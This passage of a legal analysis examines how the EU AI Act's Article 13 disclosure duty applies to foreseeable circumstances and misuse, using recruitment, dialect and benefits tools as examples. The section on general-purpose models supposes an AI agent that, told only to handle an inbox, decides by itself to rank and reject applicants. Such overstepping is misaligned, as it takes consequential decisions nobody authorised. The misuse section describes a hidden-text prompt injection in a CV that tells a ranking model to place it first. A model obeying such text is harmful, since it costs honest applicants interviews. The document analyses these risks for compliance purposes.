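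The Act does not expressly require a literature search, but a provider cannot take account of the state of the art without following the literature. The Medical Devices Regulation is more specific. Its Annex III lists the information a manufacturer's post-market surveillance plan must cover, including specialist literature, databases, complaints from users and public information about similar devices. A provider of recruitment software could sensibly use the same list.

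Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely heavily on press reports. Providers can easily learn of notorious failures from them, but are less likely to learn of unpublicized ones, such as the rejection of a nurse who never finds out why a hospital turned her down. Reports of harm also count as evidence under the Act. When the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III, it must consider harm that has already occurred, as shown by "reports or documented allegations" submitted to authorities or by other reports.

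Some circumstances may be identifiable only by the people they affect. Nurses who have taken parental leave know how their CVs describe it, and disabled applicants know which details tend to count against them. Article 9 does not require providers to consult either group, but it does require them to consider whether the system is likely to affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. For many systems, that would be hard to do well without speaking to anyone concerned.

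### When failing to look is a breach

When the Act requires a provider to look for risks, failing to look is itself an infringement. A provider that sells an untested CV tool breaches Article 9, and one that never examines its training data for bias breaches Article 10. This is true even if the tool later turns out to treat everyone fairly.

Article 13 concerns the contents of the instructions, so a provider infringes it by leaving out a known or foreseeable circumstance. A provider that never looked for a problem that a competent firm would have found has breached both the duty to investigate and the duty to disclose. If it investigated properly but still missed a problem, it has probably breached neither, at least until the problem comes to light.

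Failing to consult the research literature, incident databases or affected groups is not an infringement in itself, but it weakens the provider's position in a dispute. A provider that has read the main research on CV screening can argue that a problem it omitted was obscure. If it has read nothing, it has no basis for judging what was obscure, and an authority could reasonably doubt that its risk analysis met Article 9.

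A provider should search more thoroughly for risks when the stakes are higher. An error in a tool that decides which nurses a hospital interviews can keep someone from getting a job, so the provider should test it across the groups likely to apply. The provider need not study how the tool would perform with deck officers if no shipping company will use it, because the disclosure duty is tied to the tool's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

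### How monitoring turns the unforeseen into the known

Even a careful provider will not foresee some circumstances. Article 72 therefore requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, by "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing relevant data on how they perform throughout their lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and where relevant the provider must analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. Providers cannot collect sensitive operational data from police forces, so they may learn less about systems used in law enforcement.

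At launch, for example, the missing page in CVs from one phone app was neither known nor foreseeable, so the provider could lawfully leave it out of the instructions for use. Once a hospital reports the problem, it is known, and whether anyone could have predicted it no longer matters. The defence in C-300/95, by contrast, depends only on the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation.

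The Act does not expressly require providers to update their instructions after such a discovery, whereas Article 83 of the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to use what they learn from surveillance to update, among other things, the instructions for use. A provider could argue from this difference that its duty ended when it delivered a system with accurate instructions. It could add that Article 13 requires instructions to "accompany" the system, which suggests a single delivery.

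The better view is that a provider must update its instructions if it later learns of a circumstance that may lead to risks. Article 9 requires the provider to regularly review its risk management process, and the instructions are one of the measures in that process. Article 72 requires the provider to check its system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements, which include complete and correct instructions, and instructions that omit a circumstance the provider now knows about are no longer complete.

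Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), while point (c) only requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring. Providers must still act on those risks eventually, because the risk management process repeats throughout the system's life. At the next review, a newly discovered risk is a known one, so the provider must identify it under point (a) and take measures against it.

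Customers who already have the system should receive the update too, since they are the most exposed to the problem. Article 20 applies when a provider considers, or has "reason to consider", that a system it has placed on the market does not conform with the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. "Reason to consider" means the provider cannot avoid the duty by ignoring the evidence.

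This does not help with systems exempt under the transitional rule for products already on sale. Article 20 does not apply to them either, so a private hospital with such a tool might never receive a warning under the Act.

Providers have a separate duty to report serious incidents no later than 15 days after becoming aware of them. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the draft explains when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident. That explanation should not limit what providers must disclose under Article 13, because awareness depends on what the provider actually knows, while Article 13 also covers foreseeable risks.

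The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission must now issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and that providers must still have a monitoring system and plan. The template will be voluntary, and providers of Annex III systems may have only three months to use it before the rules apply.

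### Is the standard workable?

Critics can fairly say that "foreseeable" has no clear limit. A language model can fail in more ways than anyone could list, and almost any cause looks obvious after a failure. A cautious provider will respond with a long list of warnings that nobody reads, while a small one may leave the market because it cannot do as much research as a large company. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) makes the broader argument that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly bought time without fixing this.

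The Act gives small firms some relief, but mainly in how they organise the work. Article 17 makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, and smaller firms may set up a simpler one. Under the 2024 wording of Article 63, this simplification does not exempt them from Articles 9, 13 or 72. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the Act does not mention the firm's size here. A small firm can keep a shorter file and hold fewer meetings, but it has to foresee the same risks as a large one. This is reasonable because the harm to a person, such as a nurse losing a job, is the same whatever the size of the firm that made the tool.

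A standard that counted only actual knowledge would also reward ignorance. Suppose two firms make CV tools with the same hidden bias. One tests its tool, finds the bias and has to disclose it. The other tests nothing and supplies instructions without a warning. The careless firm would have the more attractive product, and the careful firm would have a reason to stop testing. A study for the European Commission concluded that the development-risk defence considered in C-300/95 protects innovation and also pushes firms to keep up with state-of-the-art knowledge. The defence can create this opposite incentive because it depends on what was discoverable.

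This reply rules out the actual-knowledge standard, but it does not justify the accessible-science standard, which would penalise a small firm for missing a paper that its best competitors had also missed. The competent-provider standard answers most of the objection. It limits the search to what capable firms do, and a dated risk file gives the provider some protection against being judged in hindsight, because it records what the firm examined and why it dismissed some possibilities. It is still unclear what counts as competent in a field with few settled practices, and this will affect small firms most until guidance or harmonised standards describe a sufficient search.

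### A published bias that nobody tested for

A harder case helps compare the four standards. Suppose researchers publish a study showing that several CV-ranking tools that use large language models rank an applicant lower if the CV mentions an award from a disability charity. The study did not include the hospital's tool, which uses a similar model. The tool's provider has never tested it for this bias and launches it a year after the study is published.

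| Standard | Must the provider disclose the possible bias at launch? |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Probably not, because the provider knows at most that other tools have the bias |
| Inquiry | Yes, if a test would have found the bias in this tool |
| Competent provider | Yes, if capable firms follow such research and the models are similar enough |
| Accessible science | Yes, if the provider could have obtained the study and the models are similar enough |

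Under the competent-provider standard, what the provider should foresee depends largely on how similar the hospital's tool is to those in the study. If it runs on the same underlying model as one of them, the provider should expect the same bias. If it shares only the general technique and kind of training data, the bias is still a serious possibility. If it only counts years of experience and qualifications by fixed rules, the study has little bearing on it.

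The provider would also find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of bias. Recital 37 of the European Union's amendment lists bias first among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems" that the high-risk requirements address. The provider could test for it with little effort, and without using anyone's health data, by writing pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the award and comparing their rankings.

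Adding a warning about the study would not be enough, because Articles 9 and 10 still require the provider to investigate. If the provider's test finds the bias, the bias is a known circumstance, and the provider must reduce it as far as technically feasible and disclose what remains. If a sound test finds nothing, the provider has good reason to leave the warning out. If the test is inconclusive, the bias remains foreseeable, and the provider should state in the instructions that similar tools have shown the bias and that its own test could not rule it out.

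If the study appeared after launch, the provider should run the test then and, unless a sound result rules out the bias, inform the hospitals already using the tool. The continuing review under Article 9 would cover the study even if Article 72 did not. Research on other firms' tools may fall outside Article 72 because the Act defines post-market monitoring in terms of experience with the provider's own systems.

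## Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The circumstances clause covers only circumstances related to use for the system's intended purpose or to reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can leave out the dangers of any other use, even those a competent firm could foresee.

Article 3 of the Act, in the text AGORA reproduces, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, whether or not they use AI.

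Misuse in this sense does not require bad intentions. A recruiter who runs porters' CVs through a tool made for ranking nurses because the hospital has no other tool is misusing it. The definition is also not limited to any particular person's behaviour, so it can include what applicants do.

Interactions between AI systems can create risks even without misuse. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an example from surgery. One system scores each patient's risk before an operation, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider then recalibrates it on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system may now receive scores unlike those its own provider validated it on, and its alarms may become less reliable. If the ward system is meant to work with preoperative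 risk scores, this risk arises in its intended use.

### How the provider's own words fix the purpose

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The manual for the hospital's CV-sorting tool might limit it to nursing posts, while the website offers "instant shortlists for any role". The Act does not rank these sources. An authority could reasonably hold the provider to the broader claim, since hospitals may have bought the tool because of it.

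The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official account of intended purpose. They explain which systems are high-risk, but also note that a system's intended purpose matters when assessing whether it meets the requirements, including those in Article 13. They advise providers to describe a system's functions and uses unambiguously.

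According to the European Commission, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

Adding a human reviewer does not change an AI system's intended purpose. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool ranks job applicants for recruiters, who can override it. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

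The Commission published the draft on its guidelines page on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December.

The strict view does not fit the Act well. Article 3 defines the intended purpose by what the provider has specified, but the Commission also considers what customers will foreseeably do, which the Act otherwise treats as misuse. The Commission's approach is easier to defend as a rule of evidence. If a firm sells software that can obviously rank CVs and sets no clear limits on its use, it is fair to infer that the firm is content for customers to use it that way.

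### The Blue Guide on foreseeable use

The Commission's "Blue Guide", last revised in 2022, is a non-binding notice explaining the EU's product rules. The AI Act follows the same general model, so the guide is a natural place to look for the meaning of foreseeable use.

The guide tells manufacturers to consider both the use they intend and how an average user would reasonably expect to use the product. It describes foreseeable use as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The users' training and supervision also matter. A manufacturer that makes a machine tool for trained workers is not responsible if somebody else rents it to untrained consumers. By analogy, the provider of a CV-ranking tool sold to recruitment departments may assume that its users know how to recruit, but not that they know how a ranking model works.

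The guide requires less of manufacturers than the AI Act requires of providers. Manufacturers need to consider only lawful behaviour, and they need not expect users to disregard the lawful conditions of use. The Act's definition of misuse has neither limit and covers any departure from the use the provider specified. Because the guide is a Commission notice, the Act prevails over it. The guide's advice to think like an average user is still useful, but a provider should not rely on those two limits.

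### Four ways to use a ranking tool

In each case below, the classification depends on what the provider has specified and how predictable the behaviour is.

| What happens | Classification |
|---|---|
| Recruiters accept the ranking without reading any CVs, as the provider's advertising invites them to | Intended use |
| They do so although the instructions tell them to read the CVs | Foreseeable misuse |
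| The hospital ranks porters with a tool sold for all hospital jobs but tested only on nurses | Intended use |
| It does so with a tool sold only for nursing posts | Foreseeable misuse |
| Applicants send CVs in a language that the provider has excluded | Foreseeable misuse if such applicants are likely |
| A manager guesses from a low score alone that an applicant has been ill | Probably neither |
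| The manager guesses this because the tool displays "long gap in employment" beside the score | Foreseeable misuse |
| An applicant hides text in a CV to manipulate the ranking | Intended use by the hospital, under foreseeable attack |
| An intruder breaks into the software and changes the ranking | The intrusion is probably neither |

A provider can hardly call it unforeseeable that people will accept a ranking without reading the applications, because the Act itself describes the tendency to do so. Article 14 requires providers to supply their systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The European Commission also gives the example of employment agency caseworkers who "may rely heavily" on rankings to handle large numbers of applications. This example isn't evidence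 of how caseworkers behave, but experiments have found similar behaviour.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested 528 people in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). The participants chose between job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with racially unbiased ones, they chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. The experiment had lower stakes than hiring a colleague.

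For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. He gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations and randomly varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one, put in less effort and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. A provider therefore should not assume that improving its tool will make over-reliance less dangerous.

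In both experiments, the AI swayed people even though they could read the CVs. Over-reliance can therefore occur in intended use, when recruiters follow the instructions and open every CV. The provider must still disclose this circumstance even if it tells recruiters to open every CV.

**An untested job or language.** If the provider sells the tool for all hospital jobs, ranking porters is part of its intended purpose, however little the provider has tested it for that job. The provider then also has a problem under Article 9, because its tests must be appropriate to the intended purpose. If it sells the tool only for nursing posts, ranking porters is misuse that the provider can easily foresee, especially if the software accepts any job description.

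Language differs because the applicants choose it. A German hospital may receive CVs in English or Romanian without having decided to use the tool for either, and few recruiters will sort applications by language before uploading them. A provider whose manual excludes those languages should still expect customers to upload CVs written in them. It need not prepare for languages that no applicant to its customers is likely to use.

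**Inferring health.** The tool is meant to rank applicants, not to help anyone work out who has been ill. Whether the provider should foresee such guesses depends on how easily people could make them from the tool's output. People are more likely to speculate about an applicant's health if the tool displays an employment gap than if it shows only a score of 41, which reveals little about health.

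The better view is that foreseeable misuse includes predictable unlawful use. The provider might object that using such a guess to reject someone is generally unlawful under data protection or equality law, and that the Blue Guide counts only lawful behaviour. But the circumstances clause exists partly to protect fundamental rights, and people often violate those rights by breaking the law. If unlawful behaviour didn't count, a provider could ignore much of the discrimination its customers might foreseeably commit.

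If the software itself ranks people lower because their CVs contain signs of illness, the risk comes from its intended use, since nobody at the hospital is misusing it.

**Manipulation by an attacker.** Suppose an applicant adds white text on a white background to their CV, telling the language model inside the tool to rank it first. The applicant is attacking the tool, but the hospital is still using it for its intended purpose. The trick is therefore a foreseeable circumstance of intended use if the provider could have foreseen it, and it may unfairly cost other applicants an interview. Article 15 specifically mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, so providers should consider such tricks.

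An intruder who breaks into the software is not using it in the ordinary sense, and the Act treats the break-in mainly as a cybersecurity problem, which falls under the accuracy clause. The circumstances clause may also apply, because the hospital unknowingly continues to use the corrupted ranking for its intended purpose.

### Narrow purposes and forbidden uses

A provider would gain little by defining its tool's purpose narrowly to escape the duty, for example as "ranking CVs in German for nursing posts, with full human review". A narrower purpose leaves more uses outside it, but the circumstances clause still covers the predictable ones as foreseeable misuse.

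Forbidding a use in the terms of service can count against the provider, because it is evidence that the provider foresaw that use. If the terms include "customers must not use the ranking without reading the CVs", the provider has evidently thought of that misuse. The provider could answer that lawyers forbid many things nobody expects to happen, and that a ban makes the misuse less likely. Both points can be true, but neither helps if the product makes the forbidden use easy and the customer has a strong reason to ignore the ban.

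The Act encourages providers to limit a tool's intended purpose honestly to what they have tested. Article 9 ties testing to that purpose, so the provider of a tool for nurses need not test it on every other job. The deployer must follow the instructions.

Providers can avoid these disclosure duties more effectively by keeping a system out of the high-risk category, because Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission accepts that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose includes none of the listed uses. A firm that sells a writing assistant, consistently excludes recruitment and never advertises it for that use may therefore not have to provide Article 13 instructions, even if some customers predictably use it to rank CVs. Foreseeable misuse extends a provider's duties when its system is already high-risk, but does not by itself make a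 system high-risk. The Commission takes a strict view of vague or inconsistent exclusions, which makes Article 13 harder to avoid this way but still possible.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

If a hospital changes a system's intended purpose, it may become the provider under Article 25 and have to meet the Article 13 duty itself. The rule depends on whether the system was already high-risk.

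If an AI system was not already high-risk, a hospital becomes its provider by changing the intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Setting up a writing assistant to rank nurses would do this. Schnurr points out that the trigger is the change of purpose, so the hospital need not alter the software.

If the system was already high-risk, the hospital becomes its provider by making a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed.

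Schnurr illustrates the rule with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer begins to evaluate existing staff for promotion with it, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes would probably be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer applies the tool to every job it advertises.
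- It regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings screen.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

The first change is especially difficult because the retailer has not touched the software. Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and using an unchanged system for another job is arguably not one. But the definition expressly covers modifications to the purpose, and that wording would mean little if such modifications always required new code. Schnurr suggests that moving from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification, but finds this less clear when a deployer expands a single listed use.

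Under the Blue Guide's rough test for products in general, as Schnurr summarises it, a change made after sale is substantial if the product then needs new safeguards because it poses a new hazard, a greater risk or a risk that the first risk assessment did not cover. Using a nurse-ranking tool to rank porters could meet that test if porters' CVs differ enough from nurses' CVs to produce new kinds of error.

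A provider can assess its tool broadly from the start so that fewer later changes count as substantial modifications. If it has already assessed a range of scoring weights, a hospital that adjusts the weights within that range has not made a substantial modification. This takes the provider more work before sale but keeps its customers from becoming providers by accident.

The same act can be both foreseeable misuse and a change of purpose. If the original provider could foresee that the hospital might rank porters, it should have warned against this, and the hospital may become the provider if it ranks them anyway. A sensible boundary would separate a recruiter's isolated lapse from a hospital's decision to adopt the new use, but the Act does not state one. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 but does not appear to have published a draft.

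### Systems built on general-purpose models

A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose assistant clearly becomes the provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. In Schnurr's example, the company sends job descriptions and CVs to the assistant with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist.

An employer that gives all its staff the same assistant is a harder case. Recruiters might rank applicants themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the employer a provider. If a weak connection were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

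The European Commission's draft offers some guidance, although it does not address this exact case. It exempts a tool that only organises CV information in a searchable database, but it treats any assessment of a candidate's suitability as evaluation, including scores and qualitative judgements that appreciably influence the decision. By that reasoning, asking the assistant to list each applicant's qualifications is probably not a high-risk use, but asking it which applicant is strongest is one. An employee can move from the first request to the second in a single sentence, and the employer may not be aware of it.

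Schnurr also identifies a problem with comparing a system before and after a change. A high-risk system has an initial conformity assessment that records its purpose, but a general-purpose assistant usually has none, so the provider's marketing and terms of service have to serve as the baseline.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the question harder. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to "deal with the recruitment inbox", and the agent decides to rank the applicants and reject half of them, although neither the hospital chose it nor its maker sold it as a ranking tool. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose in practice emerges from their own behaviour. The European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions together, but only if they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose, which leaves open whose intention counts.

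In this example, the hospital's instruction is probably enough to make it responsible, since handling applications is a predictable part of dealing with a recruitment inbox. But if the hospital has become the provider without realising it, it will not have written any instructions for use. If the agent's maker never intended a high-risk use, Article 13 did not require it to write them. The recruiters would then have no Article 13 warning about a system that is already rejecting applicants.

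## When a circumstance becomes a risk to fundamental rights

Once a provider knows which uses to consider, it has to decide which circumstances of those uses may put someone's rights at risk. The provider must work out how technical facts such as CV layouts, dialects or deleted recordings connect to a right, because the Charter does not mention them.

Before a provider can estimate the probability and severity of a harm, it has to describe the circumstance, work out how it affects people, and find the Charter right that protects them from that effect.

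### From a technical fact to a right

The table traces three circumstances in this way, one for each tool. The hospital's tool sorts CVs, the dialect tool infers asylum applicants' origin from their speech, and the benefits tool summarises recorded interviews with claimants and recommends whether to pay them.

| Step | CV-sorting tool | Dialect tool | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstance | The tool learned from past hires with mostly unbroken careers | The training recordings include few speakers from one border region | The tool deletes the audio once it has written the summary |
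| Effect on a person | A nurse back from parental leave ranks too low to get an interview | The tool places an applicant in the wrong country, and an official concludes that she is lying | A claimant cannot prove that the summary omits what she said about her illness |
| Charter right | Non-discrimination (Article 21) | Asylum (Article 18) | Effective remedy (Article 47) |
| What affects probability | How far she falls in the ranking, and whether recruiters read lower-ranked CVs | How many applicants speak the dialect, and how far officials rely on the result | How often summaries omit something important, and how often claimants need to challenge them |
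| Severity | Loss of a job, perhaps at every hospital that uses the tool | Possible return to a country where she faces persecution | Loss of income, with little chance of contesting it |

For the CV tool, the hardest step is identifying which fundamental right is at risk. Women take most parental leave, so a penalty for career gaps falls mainly on women, even though a career gap is not a protected characteristic. Under EU equality law, this is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. The provider therefore needs to know something about who takes leave as well as how its software works.

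The probability of harm also depends on both the tool and its users. Suppose the bias pushes 30% of returning nurses out of the top twenty, and recruiters open the CVs of only one in ten of those nurses. Then, because of the bias, recruiters don't open the CVs of 27% of returning nurses (0.3 × 0.9). If recruiters opened every CV, that figure would be zero, although some recruiters might still follow the ranking.

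The provider of the dialect tool has to follow the tool's effect as far as the official's decision, because the tool's result may change that decision. A provider could easily stop the analysis too early, reasoning that the tool only identifies a dialect and that an official decides the case. The possible harm is so severe that even a small probability matters.

The benefits tool can put a right at risk even when its output is correct, so a provider that looks only for wrong outputs would miss this risk. The summary may be accurate and the refusal correct, but the claimant has still lost the best evidence for testing them.

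Article 7 of the Act can help in judging severity. It lists what the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III, including how intense the harm may be, how many people it may affect, how far they depend on the outcome, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Outcomes with an adverse impact on fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Providers are not bound by this list in their own risk analysis, but it would be hard to call a lost interview minor merely because the nurse can apply again.

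### Interference and violation

The Charter allows the law to limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate, so an interference with a right is not always a violation. For example, any tool that processes CVs interferes with the right to data protection to some extent, but usually lawfully.

In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and member states, treats any potential interference with a right as a fundamental rights risk. It leaves it to the courts to decide whether a violation has occurred. But elsewhere in the study, it asks providers to assess the severity and likelihood of a violation, which is a narrower test.

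The broad view goes somewhat further than the Act's definition of risk, which requires a possible harm, but it is still the more practical starting point for instructions. Whether an interference is justified depends largely on the deployer's reasons and safeguards, and the provider writes one set of instructions for many deployers. The provider can cover routine data processing in a sentence and give more space to interferences that could do serious harm.

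The circumstances clause applies to systems used by private deployers, such as private hospitals, whether or not the Charter binds them directly. It covers private recruitment tools as well as public ones, and it would protect very few applicants if private employers' decisions could not put their rights at risk. The Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, but some of its rights can also apply directly between private parties. The Court of Justice held this for the ban on religious discrimination and the right to an effective remedy in *Egenberger* (2018), a case about a job applicant and a church employer.

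### Harms that come from a deployer's policy

In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through "adequate technical information". The same limit applies to the circumstances clause, because that clause covers the risks referred to in Article 9(2).

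Suppose the hospital's policy is to interview only the top twenty applicants. The provider did not make that policy and cannot change it by redesigning the system. It could argue that any resulting harm falls outside Article 9(3) and that the hospital is responsible for its own choices. This is partly reasonable, because a software firm cannot supervise every customer's recruitment.

The argument leaves out the second half of the provision. A warning is information, and it may persuade the hospital to change its policy. Article 9(5) lists the information required by Article 13 among the measures for dealing with risks. Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse, which is often the deployer's choice. If risks that result from a deployer's choices fell outside the article, its references to misuse would have little effect.

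But this reply is too broad if it counts any warning as technical information, including one like "Please treat applicants fairly". Some warning could slightly reduce almost any harm, so Article 9(3) would exclude almost nothing, and the word "technical" would be redundant.

A workable test is whether the provider knows something about the system that would help an ordinary deployer reduce the risk. The provider of the CV tool may know that the scores of the twentieth and thirtieth applicants usually differ by less than the tool's margin of error. A hospital with this technical information can interview more people or check the CVs near the cut-off, so the provider should disclose that a strict cut-off may lead to unfair rejections. If the hospital instead refuses to hire anyone who cannot work nights, the harm would be the same without the tool, and the provider has no information that would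 help reduce it.

Secrecy is a harder case. Two deployers told FRA that asylum applicants do not learn that officials have used an AI system to search for information about their countries. The provider of such a system does not control what the authority tells applicants. But if the provider of the dialect tool knows that native speakers would notice certain errors that officials would miss, it can advise the authority to show applicants the result. The risk then falls within Article 9(3). A general policy of secrecy that is unrelated to anything the provider knows about its system probably falls outside it.

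The test refers to an ordinary deployer because the same instructions go to every customer. If it depended on the particular customer, a provider would not have to warn a hospital that was determined to ignore warnings, even though applicants there would most need the protection.

Warnings should also count as mitigation, because otherwise Article 9(3) would exclude any risk that no design change could reduce, however grave. A tool with a defect that cannot be fixed could then avoid the requirement that its residual risk be acceptable. The provider can usually still reduce the risk by telling deployers when not to use the tool, and this keeps the risk within the article.

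### Remove, mitigate, inform

Under Article 9(5), design changes come first, then mitigation of the risks that remain, and then information and training for deployers.

To address the parental-leave problem, the provider would first retrain the CV tool so that career gaps no longer lower an applicant's ranking. If some effect remained, the provider could add an alert prompting recruiters to review the affected applicants again. It would then explain the remaining problem in the instructions for use.

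Information comes last in the list, but the provider must supply it even when the other measures work. The words "where appropriate" qualify the mitigation measures and the training, not the information. What the provider must disclose still depends on Article 13, which covers circumstances that "may lead to" a risk.

| What the provider has done | Must it still disclose the circumstance? |
|---|---|
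| Removed the effect of career gaps and confirmed this by testing | No, because the circumstance no longer leads to the risk |
| Removed the effect by default, but hospitals can restore it in the settings | Yes, including what the setting does |
| Reduced the effect by half | Yes, including what remains |
| Added an alert for recruiters | Yes, because the alert works only if recruiters respond to it |
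| Judged the remaining effect acceptable | Yes, because the clause has no exception for acceptable risks |

Providers can reasonably leave out risks they have eliminated, since a history of old defects would make the instructions longer and distract from current ones. They have a much weaker case for leaving out a risk when its mitigation depends on the deployer. For example, a recruitment office may well switch off an alert if it does not know why the alert appears.

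Accepted risks raise a similar problem. The provider must judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable, and that judgement usually relies on assumptions about the deployer. For example, the provider might accept a small bias in the CV tool because it expects recruiters to read every application. The hospital needs to know about that assumption, because the judgement no longer holds if recruiters read only the first twenty.

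A measure that protects one right can also create a risk to another. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the requirements interact. For example, deleting the audio of a benefits interview protects the claimant's personal data but makes it harder for her to contest a refusal. The provider could keep the audio until the time for an appeal has passed. If it deletes the audio earlier, it should disclose the effect on appeals, even though its purpose was to protect another right.

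### What providers look for in practice

For its study, published on 4 December 2025, FRA's researchers carried out 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits systems in use or under development in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts.

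None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. One provider in employment held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. It regarded these meetings as risk management, although it did not call them that. Another provider said that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify internal guidelines.

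| Field | Rights that providers and deployers mainly raised | A relevant right that none of them raised |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Non-discrimination, data protection, effective remedy | Liberty |
| Education | Non-discrimination, privacy, data protection | Education |
| Employment | Non-discrimination | Freedom to choose an occupation and engage in work |
| Law enforcement | Non-discrimination, raised by one deployer | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
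| Public benefits | Non-discrimination, privacy, data protection | Social security and social assistance |

In four of the five fields, the right that nobody raised is closely related to the system's purpose. A tool that assesses children's reading may affect what education they get, and a tool that helps decide benefit claims may affect whether people get social assistance. Interviewees sometimes described the harm without connecting it to the right. One provider in public benefits mentioned loss of income, and several people in education accepted that their system could misjudge a child's reading.

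The asylum interviews contain an example of an analysis that stopped too early. The provider of a dialect detection system said it saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that evidence from the system might influence the decision. An expert explained that if such a system failed to recognise a dialect, officials would presume the applicant was lying.

Deployers can sometimes identify risks that the provider has missed. A deployer in education realised that a reading tool might underrate children who speak another language at home, because they might not know certain words or references. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools register pupils as second-language learners. Providers of similar tools now have good reason to foresee this problem.

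FRA says its interviews do not represent all providers and deployers in these fields, and it does not compare countries because the systems differed. The interviews covered only one provider and two deployers in law enforcement. FRA struggled to find willing participants, and because they remained anonymous, outsiders cannot check what they said against their systems. The interviews also took place before the high-risk rules applied and before much of the guidance existed. These limits make them a poor basis for estimating how many providers will comply in December 2027, but they are still good evidence that competent technical teams can overlook an obvious right.

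Such oversights do not lower the legal standard, because what a competent provider should foresee does not depend on what others in its field overlook.

FRA's non-binding opinions address this gap. FRA wants the standards under Article 9, and the template for deployers' impact assessments, to always cover privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and effective remedies. They should also cover the other rights that matter in each field, with practical examples. FRA calls for public investment in testing and in evidence about which safeguards work, and for independent oversight bodies with enough money and expertise. It wants the definition of an AI system to be read broadly, and the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to be read narrowly. It also says that simplifying the law must not reduce existing protection.

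One expert described a quicker way to start, in which their organisation first asks exactly what the system does and where, then excludes the irrelevant rights from the 50 covered by its questionnaire. This seems sensible, provided that whoever excludes a right records the reason.

### Rating each right separately

After identifying the affected right, the provider must still estimate probability and severity. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) sets out a method for doing this. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, prepared it for the European Commission's research department to help researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their projects.

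The document says it "does not constitute official EU guidance". Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but following it does not give a provider a presumption of compliance with Article 9 or 13.

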